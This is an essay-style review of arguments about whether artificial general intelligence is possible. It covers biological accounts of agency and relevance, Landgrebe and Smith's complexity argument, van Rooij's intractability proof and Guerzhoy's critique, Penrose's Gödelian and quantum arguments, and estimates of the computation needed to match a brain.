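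The planning program in their example is also an old-fashioned kind of AI, in which people write down facts one by one. They anticipate the objection that deep-learning systems find patterns nobody listed. They reply that the training data and the algorithm's design still implicitly fix the system's possibilities, and that people choose the score that training improves. Both points are true, but choosing a score doesn't determine what a network will learn in order to raise it. A network trained to predict the next word in carpentry manuals is scored only on its predictions, but to predict well it may have to learn something about what chisels do to wood.

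The argument depends heavily on the word "implicitly". Suppose a robot's sensors measure the engine block's shape, weight and hardness, and the robot has a model of how objects move and break. It could simulate a thousand ways of bringing block and coconut together and keep the ones that open the coconut, without anyone having entered a fact about coconuts and corners. Roli and colleagues could say that the solution was implicit in the model, but it was also implicit in what a person can learn by looking at the block and lifting it. If being implicit rules out a real discovery by the robot, they need to show that people's discoveries go beyond what was implicit in their brains and senses, and the screwdriver example doesn't show this.

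Many robotics researchers agree that nobody can list affordances in advance, and conclude that robots should learn them. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes a full model of affordances as a kind of world model, which predicts how the world will change if the robot acts in a certain way. Such predictions are an answer to the charge of blind luck, because they let a robot reject a bad sequence of actions without trying it. But the robot has to work out from raw sensory data which objects and properties to represent, which the survey counts as a challenge. A robot whose model left out weight would never invent the plumb line. This is a real difficulty for engineers, but it is far from a proof of impossibility.

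Roli and colleagues add that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from the history of its own organisation. This is false even of a turnstile, which opens when pushed only if someone has inserted a coin. In *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that a language model's weights, together with the text it is currently processing, are exactly such a history, and suspects that the phrase is an obscure way of saying "memory". That isn't quite fair, since Roli and colleagues mean the history of a system that builds and repairs itself, which a language model does not do. But if so, organisms differ from programs in producing themselves, and the appeal to fixed lists adds nothing to the argument.

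Behind these arguments is a bolder claim that organisms do some things no computer can. Roli and colleagues follow the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that any algorithmic model of a living system must be incomplete. They compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The comparison helps them less than it seems to, because they concede that relevant statements of this kind are exceedingly rare in practice, and that one can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it missed. A machine that failed to match organisms only in rare cases could still do everything people ask of an AGI.

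### Relevance and whose goals it serves

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument without lists of uses. Relevance realization is the paper's term for picking out what matters in a situation with an indefinite number of features. For example, a driver who hears a bang has to attend to the steering and ignore the colour of the dashboard, the song on the radio and the day of the week, without checking each in turn.

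They argue that an algorithm can't do this because of a regress. To search for relevant features, a program needs a well-defined set of features to search. Choosing that set already requires judging what is relevant, so the program needs a second search to choose it, a third to choose the set for the second, and so on. Rules of thumb don't help, because the program must first recognise which rule suits the situation.

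The regress stops, however, if the system begins with a tendency to notice certain things, as bacteria do. Jaeger and colleagues describe how a bacterium tells food from poison by a habit that evolved through trial and error over countless generations. They stress that it has no awareness of what it is doing and very little flexibility. But if trial and error can give a bacterium a habit that counts as basic relevance realization, it is hard to see why trial and error in training couldn't give a machine an equally good one. A simple program can also imitate the bacterium by keeping its direction while the sugar is increasing and otherwise changing direction more often.

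Jaeger and colleagues would reply that the program isn't doing this for its own sake, because a system that can't perish, or at least suffer damage, has no reason to act, so nothing is relevant to it. That may well be true, but something can be relevant to a goal that someone else supplied. They themselves describe relevance as depending on an organism's goals and on how the situation helps or hinders them. A ship's navigator may not want to visit the port her employer has chosen, but she still has to notice the reefs.

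The navigator is alive, and a defender of the argument could say that she learned to notice dangers through a lifetime of caring what happened to her. The argument then becomes an empirical claim that only a creature with something to lose can learn to pick out what matters. This claim can be tested by giving machines with nothing to lose problems unlike any in their training. If a machine reliably picked out what mattered in those problems, that would be evidence against the claim.

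The argument also depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. Jaeger takes it to include a list of abilities drawn up by Herbert Roitblat, among them reasoning, learning, common sense, and "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". If a system must choose its own goals to be generally intelligent, and only self-producing systems can do so, no chatbot qualifies however well it performs. But this gives us no reason to expect a chatbot to fail at any particular task. Jaeger accepts that algorithms outperform people at many well-defined tasks. He expects them to fail where the task is unclear or the information misleading, and people can test this prediction about performance.

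Some human work involves setting goals. A biologist decides which question to study and drops it when the results are dull. A machine told to find useful drugs would also need to set and revise smaller goals, but it could do this without choosing the larger one. Dan Bruiger doubts that the two can be separated so easily. In *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018), he contrasts living things, whose main product is themselves, with machines that make something else for their owners. Such machines have only their programmers' priorities, and he questions whether they could have all the abilities that people want from AGI. He may be right, but he mainly warns about trading control for autonomy and doesn't identify an ability that a tool would lack.

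Roli and colleagues admit that observers might be unable to tell a sophisticated program that mimics agency from a true agent, but argue that their theory is still better because it explains more about organisms, including how they repair themselves. It may be the better account of organisms, but AGI is a matter of performance. If a program always gives the correct diagnosis, patients get the right treatment even if the program only mimics agency. Having something at stake could matter a great deal to whether the program feels anything without improving its diagnoses.

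### Brains that nobody can program

According to Jaeger, computers separate software from hardware, but cells do not. A cell's genes specify the enzymes that read those same genes, as if a program were continually building the computer it ran on. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette (2026) finds a similar difference between computers and brains. He defines programming as giving something instructions in view of a goal, and argues that nothing programs a brain in this sense. Evolution doesn't, because the genome contains no map of the brain's connections, and natural selection works on random changes that are rarely so specific. The brain doesn't program itself by changing its synapses either, because those changes follow their own processes. A cat, for example, can't use them to reprogram itself to play chess.

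Brette also rejects the inference from McCulloch and Pitts's work that the brain is a computer. Their networks can carry out any logical function, but only if somebody chooses the right connections. A heap of transistors could also compute anything if somebody wired it correctly, but that doesn't make the heap a computer. In a model, the modeller decides which quantities are settings and which change as the network runs. Brette says a brain has no such division, because the strengths of its synapses change as part of the same activity.

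This is a good reason not to call the brain a computer in the literal sense, but not a reason to think that computers can't do what brains do. Nobody can program a pendulum clock either, but a computer can easily calculate where its hands will be. Brette himself treats whether the brain is a computer and whether it computes as separate questions.

The contrast is also weaker for machines that learn. Training changes a neural network's weights by a fixed rule, much as Brette says lawful processes change synapses. The resemblance is limited, because engineers choose the rule and the data, and many systems stop learning after training. But a machine that kept changing its weights as it worked would have no sharp division between settings and activity, which Brette thinks is also true of brains.

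### Machines that keep themselves going

In *Biological and Technological Information Processing*, a talk at the AGI-25 conference, the biologist Michael Levin says he thinks categories such as "living things versus computers" hold science back. He places cells, animals, robots and software on one continuum, with no sharp line between organisms and machines. He uses William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, and by that definition even tissue has some intelligence. His laboratory prevented tadpoles from growing their usual eyes and gave each one an eye on its tail. The nerve from this eye never reached the brain, but the tadpoles could still learn to respond to light. The team also changed the pattern of voltages in flatworms so that they grew two heads after being cut. When the researchers cut these worms again, the worms regrew two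 heads, though their genes had not changed.

Levin calls such tissue reprogrammable, which seems to contradict Brette, but the two use the word differently. Levin's team altered one target, and the worm's cells built the head without step-by-step instructions. The team could not have given the worm arbitrary instructions in the way a programmer can give them to a computer.

Levin argues for a continuum by pointing out that every person developed gradually from a single cell, with no special jump. This doesn't refute Jaeger, who draws his line between the living and the non-living, because an egg cell is already alive. A stronger objection to Jaeger is Levin's report that networks of chemicals inside cells can learn in six ways, including by association. Levin says this ability follows from the mathematics of the networks, and a non-living system could have the same mathematics. He also argues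 that software can be embodied without a robot, because it may act in spaces other than the three-dimensional one that people notice. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an AI needs a robot body, but Jaeger's objection is that software doesn't produce itself.

Jaeger sees no reason why a program couldn't imitate autopoiesis, or self-production, and researchers have long known how to make self-producing patterns in simulations. But to actually produce itself, he thinks, an algorithm would need to build its own hardware, for its own purposes, from materials far more adaptable than today's chips. He considers this very unlikely any time soon. Roli and colleagues leave open another route, in which engineers build a robot or computer from living cells.

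Hinrichs and colleagues suggest that some of the physical requirements may be easier to meet than this implies. They studied dusty plasmas, which are clouds of charged grains in an ionised gas. The grains can form spirals that channel the flow of particles around them, and that flow creates the attraction that holds the spirals together. If the flow stops, the spirals fall apart. The researchers conclude that the plasmas meet their conditions for minimal physical autonomy, though they don't claim that the plasmas are alive. The plasmas can't pass on instructions for building copies of themselves, and in the laboratory they depend on an outside power supply. Self-copying computer programs, by contrast, passed on information to their copies but did nothing to maintain themselves physically.

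Hinrichs and colleagues consider it decisive that someone can pause a simulation indefinitely, while a plasma has to keep going or vanish. This can't be the whole difference between life and software. Laboratories freeze bacteria for years and then revive them, and the bacteria have as much at stake afterwards as they did before. Being unable to pause also doesn't make something intelligent, since a plasma can't pause and isn't intelligent.

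Ali Hossaini accepts the biologists' account of agency but thinks machines might acquire it. In *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025), he argues that intelligence doesn't by itself motivate anything to act, and that evolution produced agents long before it produced intelligent ones. Bacteria gather energy and reproduce, while viruses are inert outside a host cell. He describes a crude robot from 1998 whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He thinks that if a machine like that could also fuel itself and make its own replacements, it could spread like zebra mussels and do widespread harm without being intelligent.

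Hossaini names no machine that does all this, so for now it is only a possibility. He still wants engineering standards that forbid machines from drawing energy directly from their environment, and audits of the energy that digital systems use. A machine that evaded those audits might have everything Jaeger finds missing from today's AI, including goals of its own and the risk of dying, and still be unable to do algebra.

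## Whether human intelligence is beyond what a computer can model or learn

Jaeger and his colleagues base their argument on what organisms do for themselves. Other critics use mathematics to argue that no program on any machine could match human intelligence, or that nobody could ever find such a program.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the obstacle they rely on. A task is uncomputable if no program can do it, even with unlimited time. It is intractable if programs can do it but take too long on large cases to be useful. It is unlearnable if a good program exists but no feasible training on examples would find it. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argues that human mathematical insight is uncomputable. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that learning to behave like a person is intractable.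 Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think there is an earlier obstacle, because nobody can obtain the mathematical model that the program would have to run.

### A model that nobody can build

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue roughly as follows:

1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer it is to write a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nerves that produce thought.
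3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is complex.
6. So AGI is impossible.

By "complex" they don't mean complicated. A chip with a billion transistors is complicated, but its designers can predict almost exactly what it will do. The philosopher Jonathan Simon, in a review of the book, lists seven features that a complex system has in their sense. In Simon (2023) they are roughly these:

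- Its parts and its boundary change over time.
- Its parts have different roles, which can also change, so their masses and speeds are not enough to explain how they interact.
- All the basic physical forces act in it together.
- It is non-ergodic, which means that averaging over its possible states doesn't predict the path it will take.
- A supply of energy stops it from settling down.
- Its surroundings affect which states it can be in.
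- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later.

The mathematical argument depends mostly on non-ergodicity, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026) explain in *Why machines will still not rule the world* with a gamble described by Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the expected gain is 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times her original money. If a very large number of people each started with £100 and played 100 rounds, their average wealth would be about £13,000, but a typical player would have about 52 pence, so the average across players is a poor guide to what will happen to any one of them.

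The gamble is non-ergodic but easy to model, since both figures come from a line of arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems lack the regularity that makes the gamble easy to model. That may be true, but then their argument depends on the other features on the list, because non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model.

Landgrebe and Smith also apply the idea to machine learning. Training reduces a network's errors on past examples. Those errors are a reliable guide to future errors only if the future examples come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up equally often. They argue that human life changes too much for this condition ever to hold. They are right that there is then no mathematical guarantee of how the system will perform, but it can still work. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds can cope with the traffic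 in Naples without such a guarantee.

### Forecasting one storm and producing storms

Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue in *Why machines do not understand* that a machine can at best partially emulate a mind, just as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. But a weather model might serve either of two purposes.

A computer model might predict a particular course of events, such as whether it will rain in Paris in three weeks. Chaos makes this very hard. Suppose a temperature error of a hundredth of a degree doubles every two days. After 20 days it has grown 1,024-fold, to about 10 degrees, and the forecast is useless.

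The same weather program could instead reproduce how storms generally behave. Its storms would form in the right season, grow over warm water and weaken over land, even if none matched a real storm on a real date. Chaos is far less of a problem here, because any realistic storm will do. Simon makes this distinction for hurricanes. It may be impossible to predict the minute when a particular hurricane reaches land, but researchers can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do.

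Simon thinks Landgrebe and Smith's argument at most rules out a perfect copy of a particular person, which could matter to people who hope to live on as software. But AGI only requires a system with human-level intelligence. A copy of a surgeon might choose different words from the original within a minute of being switched on and still be an excellent surgeon. Simon admits this doesn't show that anyone can build such a system, or that building one wouldn't require a very accurate model of something complex.

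The distinction also helps in assessing Landgrebe and Smith's reply to an argument from physics. If the physicist David Deutsch is right that a quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, then one could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles in a brain. These are good objections to copying a brain particle by particle. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would follow just one path of a non-ergodic system, so it wouldn't predict an open environment. But a human life is also just one path, and people are intelligent without being able to predict their environment in that way.

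### Whether emulation is the only route

The weakest premise in the argument is that AGI can only be built by emulation. The computer scientist William Rapaport compares it to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which requires following the same inner steps as well. For example, two programs can both alphabetise a list of names, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by splitting the list and merging the sorted halves. Each simulates the other without emulating it. Rapaport thinks most AI researchers only want to simulate human abilities.

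Landgrebe and Smith define emulation more loosely, as the imitation of one entity's behaviour by another, which creates a problem for their argument. If emulating people only means behaving as intelligently as they do, AGI requires emulation almost by definition, but emulation may not require a model that predicts the brain. A chess program, similarly, doesn't have to predict what a particular grandmaster would play. If emulation means reproducing what goes on in the brain, it plausibly does require such a model, but Landgrebe and Smith would then have to show that no system could be as intelligent without reproducing those processes.

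They argue that the whole brain is needed because partial malfunctions, such as those caused by neurological disease or intoxication, already harm people's thinking. This shows that a human brain depends on its parts, but not that every intelligent system needs those parts. Removing the spark plugs stops a petrol car, but electric cars run without them.

A defender of the argument could set emulation aside and argue that any machine dealing with weather, markets or conversations needs accurate models of them, because they are complex systems too. Simon replies that people deal with hurricanes by doing things like reading an imperfect forecast and boarding up the windows, and imperfect models are enough for that. If dealing with a hurricane requires more, people can't do it either. Similarly, Rapaport argues that a self-driving car would be good enough for most purposes if it had fewer serious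 accidents than human drivers, whereas Landgrebe and Smith demand the reliability of a mathematical proof.

Imperfect models can even have advantages. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a description of every atom in a hot-air balloon would only distract the balloonist. Animals' senses also discard most of what they could detect.

### What sort of impossibility this is

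Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The law of conservation of energy rules out any machine that produces energy from nothing, so nobody has to examine each new design. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable law about intelligence, and instead argue that each known way of modelling complex systems fails.

Rapaport therefore separates the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems adequately from the claim that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second, an impossibility like that of a program that works out, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Turing proved that no such program can exist by showing that it would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith give no such proof. They argue that a new method would take a bigger advance than calculus, and they cite Richard Feynman and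 Werner Heisenberg as having thought it impossible. This is a reason for pessimism, but great physicists can be wrong about what later mathematicians will discover. Rapaport also notes that the textbook they rely on for the theory of complex systems describes such systems as "algorithmic" and able to be understood.

In their second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the same core argument and also apply it to large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. They add material on practical intelligence, the know-how that guides much of what people do without conscious thought, and say that no training data for it could ever be available. But a machine that practises a skill produces its own data, so the lack of existing data doesn't settle whether it can learn.

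Landgrebe and Smith come closer to answering Rapaport in their 2026 paper. They think a complex system would be computable if someone knew its equations and starting conditions, but that nobody can obtain these. This makes their argument clearer, but also makes it look more like a claim about what people can find out than a theorem. They still conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence, without showing that intelligence requires such a detailed model.

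A machine may be able to do something that nobody can model adequately. In an earlier version of the argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that no mathematical model of the behaviour in human dialogues was possible, so no program could emulate it. Their later book said it was impossible even to begin collecting the data to train a network that could respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport remarked in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he thought it didn't understand what it was saying. If it did, a network learned to respond appropriately without anybody having a complete theory of conversation.

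Landgrebe and Smith distrust the tests that seem to show such progress. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems from a popular programming test. They accept that a bad test doesn't show that an ability is absent, and that models also improve measurably, though less, on tests designed to keep the answers out of their training data. They predict that constantly renewed tests will show machines failing on material unlike anything in their training. Anyone can check this prediction, which makes it more useful than an argument that no result could count against.

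### The theorem about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They infer that any AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys". Their proof concerns an idealised engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to produce human-like behaviour by learning from examples.

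Each example pairs a situation, s, with what a person did in it, b. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, and has to find a program A whose description is no longer than some limit K. The program succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of suitable ones in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something suitable. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random would be suitable, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. This margin can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

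This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours and 4 of them are suitable, so a random choice succeeds 4% of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, the program needs to succeed only 4.01% of the time. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program reliably, as long as its chance of doing so isn't negligible. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would rule out even a very poor imitation of a person.

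The proof is a reduction, meaning it turns a problem already known to be hard into the one Ingenia faces. In the hard problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, a source produces strings of 0s and 1s and labels each string 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which.

Suppose someone had a learning method that solved Ingenia's problem. They could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method, and test the resulting program on new strings. If the program clearly beat 50%, a perfect program would have to exist. If repeated attempts never produced a program that did, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose answers a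 computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves all cases of an NP-hard problem. If they are right, no fast method solves every case of Ingenia's problem either.

### What the proof leaves out

The reduction works only if Ingenia's method can learn from any source of examples that a fast program could generate, and human behaviour is just one such source. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof uses D to mean both any such source and human behaviour in particular. He argues that van Rooij and colleagues prove only that no method can learn from every such source, which researchers already knew, and that this leaves open whether a method could learn from people.

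Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the same proof to other tasks. One is sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof works the same whether the examples come from people or from this task, so if it showed that learning human behaviour is intractable, it would show the same for the brightness task. But a beginner can write a program that learns this task. Guerzhoy makes the same argument with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks have learned to classify.

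Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner could use. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A hard general problem can have easy special cases. For instance, deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists when each condition involves only two variables. To show that learning from people is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

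Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, states the theorem more carefully, saying that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". But engineers make such assumptions when they choose a design. These are part of a system's inductive bias, its tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, which suits photographs because a cat can appear anywhere in them. Although no bias helps with every possible problem, one that suits a particular problem can help enormously with it.

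Van Rooij and colleagues can point out that they only allow data that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy replies that this still includes much that no human would do, such as strings of words that break every rule of grammar. Van Rooij and colleagues also made Ingenia's task easier in other ways, and they call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. This doesn't answer the objection, because they made the task harder by asking for a method that works on so many sources.

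One could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that nobody could learn from examples. For instance, people can encrypt messages with pencil and paper, and an observer who sees only the coded messages may be unable to predict the next one. But another person without the key couldn't predict it either, so AGI doesn't need this ability. The examples might also be much easier to learn from if they included the working as well as the result. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" and some account of inductive bias, and he doesn't claim that either is impossible to give.

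By 2026 the theorem had become a case study in how formal methods can expose mistakes. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* describes it as a purported proof and uses Guerzhoy's work to illustrate its flaws. Those flaws don't settle whether AGI by learning is feasible, and Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved that it is.

Children learn to behave like people within a few years, which is some evidence that a suitable bias exists. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain they start with, and engineers might not find an equally good starting point. That would be a reason to study biology closely, though not necessarily to build anything out of cells.

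### Penrose's argument from mathematics

Penrose's argument would succeed even if engineers had unlimited data and time, because he thinks that no program at all could match human mathematical insight. It starts from Gödel's proof about unprovable truths, which Roli and colleagues also invoked. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) attributes the argument to the philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and to Penrose's books of 1989 and 1994. In outline it goes like this:

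1. Suppose that some program, F, can prove exactly those truths about whole numbers that human mathematicians can establish.
2. If F is consistent, there is a true statement, G, that F can't prove.
3. Mathematicians can see that G is true.
4. So mathematicians can establish something that F can't, and no program matches them.

The usual objection is that mathematicians can see only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this too, if it has the usual rules of arithmetic. To know that G is true, mathematicians would also have to know that F is consistent. But F would have to be a huge program that captured everything mathematicians can do, and they might be unable to check it for contradictions or even recognise it as a description of themselves. Mathematicians have also trusted inconsistent systems. Gottlob Frege thought his system had put arithmetic on a secure logical basis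 until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in 1902.

Penrose accepts that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but he thinks mathematicians can correct them and are entitled to regard their most secure methods as sound. Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption of soundness causes the contradiction. A system that could prove its own soundness would be inconsistent by Gödel's reasoning, so the contradiction may come from assuming that we know we are sound, rather than from assuming that we are machines.

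Penrose's argument also has less bearing on AGI than it seems to. Mathematicians will only ever write down a finite number of proofs, and for any finite list, some program could print it. That program might be absurdly large, and nobody would know how to write it in advance, but the obstacle would then be size or difficulty, not uncomputability. To show that AGI is impossible, Penrose would have to identify something mathematicians actually achieve that no practical program could.

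### Quantum processes in neurons

If human insight is uncomputable, something in the brain must do what no computer can. Ordinary quantum effects wouldn't be enough, because a quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary one but none that a Turing machine couldn't solve with enough time. Penrose therefore proposed new physics. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, such as being in two places at once. He suggested that gravity makes superpositions collapse, and that the outcome is uncomputable.

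Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested that this might happen in the microtubules of the brain's neurons. Microtubules are hollow protein tubes that help cells hold their shape and carry material around. Penrose and Hameroff proposed that the proteins in these tubes enter superpositions that last long enough to collapse together, and that these collapses produce moments of consciousness.

The main physical objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for superpositions to last. A superposition quickly loses its quantum character when it interacts with its surroundings, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that superpositions in neurons and microtubules would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the brain activity involved in thinking takes between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds. Even the longest-lasting superposition would therefore last only a ten-billionth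 as long as the fastest of that activity.

In 2002, Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied that Tegmark had assumed superpositions spread over much larger distances than their theory requires. Using their own assumptions, they calculated that the superpositions would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. This is at least a hundred million times longer than Tegmark's estimate, but still at least ten times too short for even the fastest activity he considered. They suggested that ordered water and charged particles around the microtubules might protect the superpositions for longer, and that energy from the cell might help maintain them. Tegmark's figures therefore don't refute every version of the theory, but the longer times depend on protection that its supporters have to demonstrate in living neurons.

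Recent experimental support is indirect. In 2024 Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and then an anaesthetic. The rats took about a minute longer than usual to lose consciousness. Wiest argued in 2025 that this and other findings favour a quantum theory of consciousness. The result suggests that microtubules play some role in anaesthesia. But a drug that alters them could affect neurons in ordinary chemical ways, so the result is weak evidence for lasting superpositions. It is no evidence that their collapse is uncomputable, which Penrose needs for his conclusion about computers.

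### What "complex" means in these arguments

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when mathematics can't predict its behaviour. They also deny that engineers could create a new kind of intelligence from a complex system that isn't a computer. But people can grow living tissue without a model that predicts what each cell will do, so the lack of such a model doesn't rule out creating an intelligence this way.

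In van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, complexity is how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. A machine with more complicated parts would still face that growth, and so would a brain learning from the same arbitrary sources.

Penrose's argument doesn't depend on complexity. The question of whether a given program will ever stop fits in one sentence, yet no program can answer it correctly in every case. If Penrose were right, a fairly simple device, living or not, that used the right physics might do something that no computer could, however complex.

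## How much computation and energy human-level thought needs

Even if an ordinary computer could in principle do everything a brain does, it might need more arithmetic or electricity than anyone can supply. Living tissue would then be necessary in practice. People who suspect this point out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, while the largest AI data centres draw close to a billion watts. The significance of that comparison depends on how much computing it takes to do a brain's work, which nobody has measured directly.

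### Four ways to size up a brain

Engineers usually measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of steps per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts, including Rosa Cao, and tried four methods of estimating the number, without assuming in any of them that the brain itself does anything resembling a FLOP.

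The first method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of between 0.1 and 1 pulses a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to model each pulse's effect, the low estimate is 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s and the high one is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This assumes that the other jobs on Cao's list, such as releasing nitric oxide, add little computation. That is plausible for slow signals, because a computer can update a spreading gas much less often than a pulse. But if every neuron needed a network as large as the one Beniaguev's team trained, the total would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s. With the smallest of the later designs, it would be about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

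The second method starts from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, in the 1990s. He thought a computer could match it with about 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 75,000 times as large, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The method assumes that the machine does everything the retina does, and that the retina is typical of the brain. Carlsmith doubts both assumptions and gives these estimates less weight, though he takes similar calculations for the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low.

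His third method uses physics to calculate an upper limit on the brain's computation from its energy supply. The fourth uses the rate at which the brain moves information as evidence of how much it computes. He mentions the fourth only briefly and did not check the estimates.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He rightly asks readers to treat these numbers with caution. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he suspects that the experts willing to talk to him leaned towards low figures. Their answers also depended on where they put the burden of proof. Some started from a simple model of the neuron and wanted evidence that it left out something important, while others started from the full biochemistry and wanted evidence that any of it could be left out.

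Carlsmith's example of a roundworm suggests that arithmetic may not be the main obstacle. *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had a map of them since 1986. Any laptop could update 7,000 connections thousands of times a second. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, because nobody knew enough about what each connection does.

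### A lifetime of thought and a training run

If a brain's computation is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, it adds up to roughly 10²⁴ FLOP over the first billion seconds of life, or about 32 years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 in 2022, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 in 2025. Those are about 20 and 500 times the brain's total, yet neither model could match people across the full range of intellectual tasks.

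So a lifetime's worth of arithmetic isn't enough, at least with the methods those companies used. This is less surprising given that a baby doesn't start from random connections. The comparison also depends on which estimate in Carlsmith's range is used. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than GPT-4's training used and a fifth of what Grok 4's used.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at the funder Open Philanthropy, used estimates like this to forecast when it would be affordable to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "biological anchors" were several guesses at how much computation the training would take. The lowest was the computation a brain does in one human lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP before adjustments. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was an estimate of all the computation done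 by our ancestors' nervous systems over the whole of evolution. She put most of the weight on guesses in between, which were based on training a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain. She combined these guesses with projections of the price of computing, companies' budgets and improvements in software, and her median forecast was about 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use resources differently, so the amount one uses is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that the brain also uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. He also thought the computation required depends on what programmers know, because a better idea can cut it a thousandfold, and nothing in biology indicates when someone will have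 that idea.

This is a good objection to using the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who asked how much computation would be enough and never claimed that a machine needs as much as a brain. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's forecast in similar terms. He thought it was useful for setting bounds and wasn't meant to pinpoint a year.

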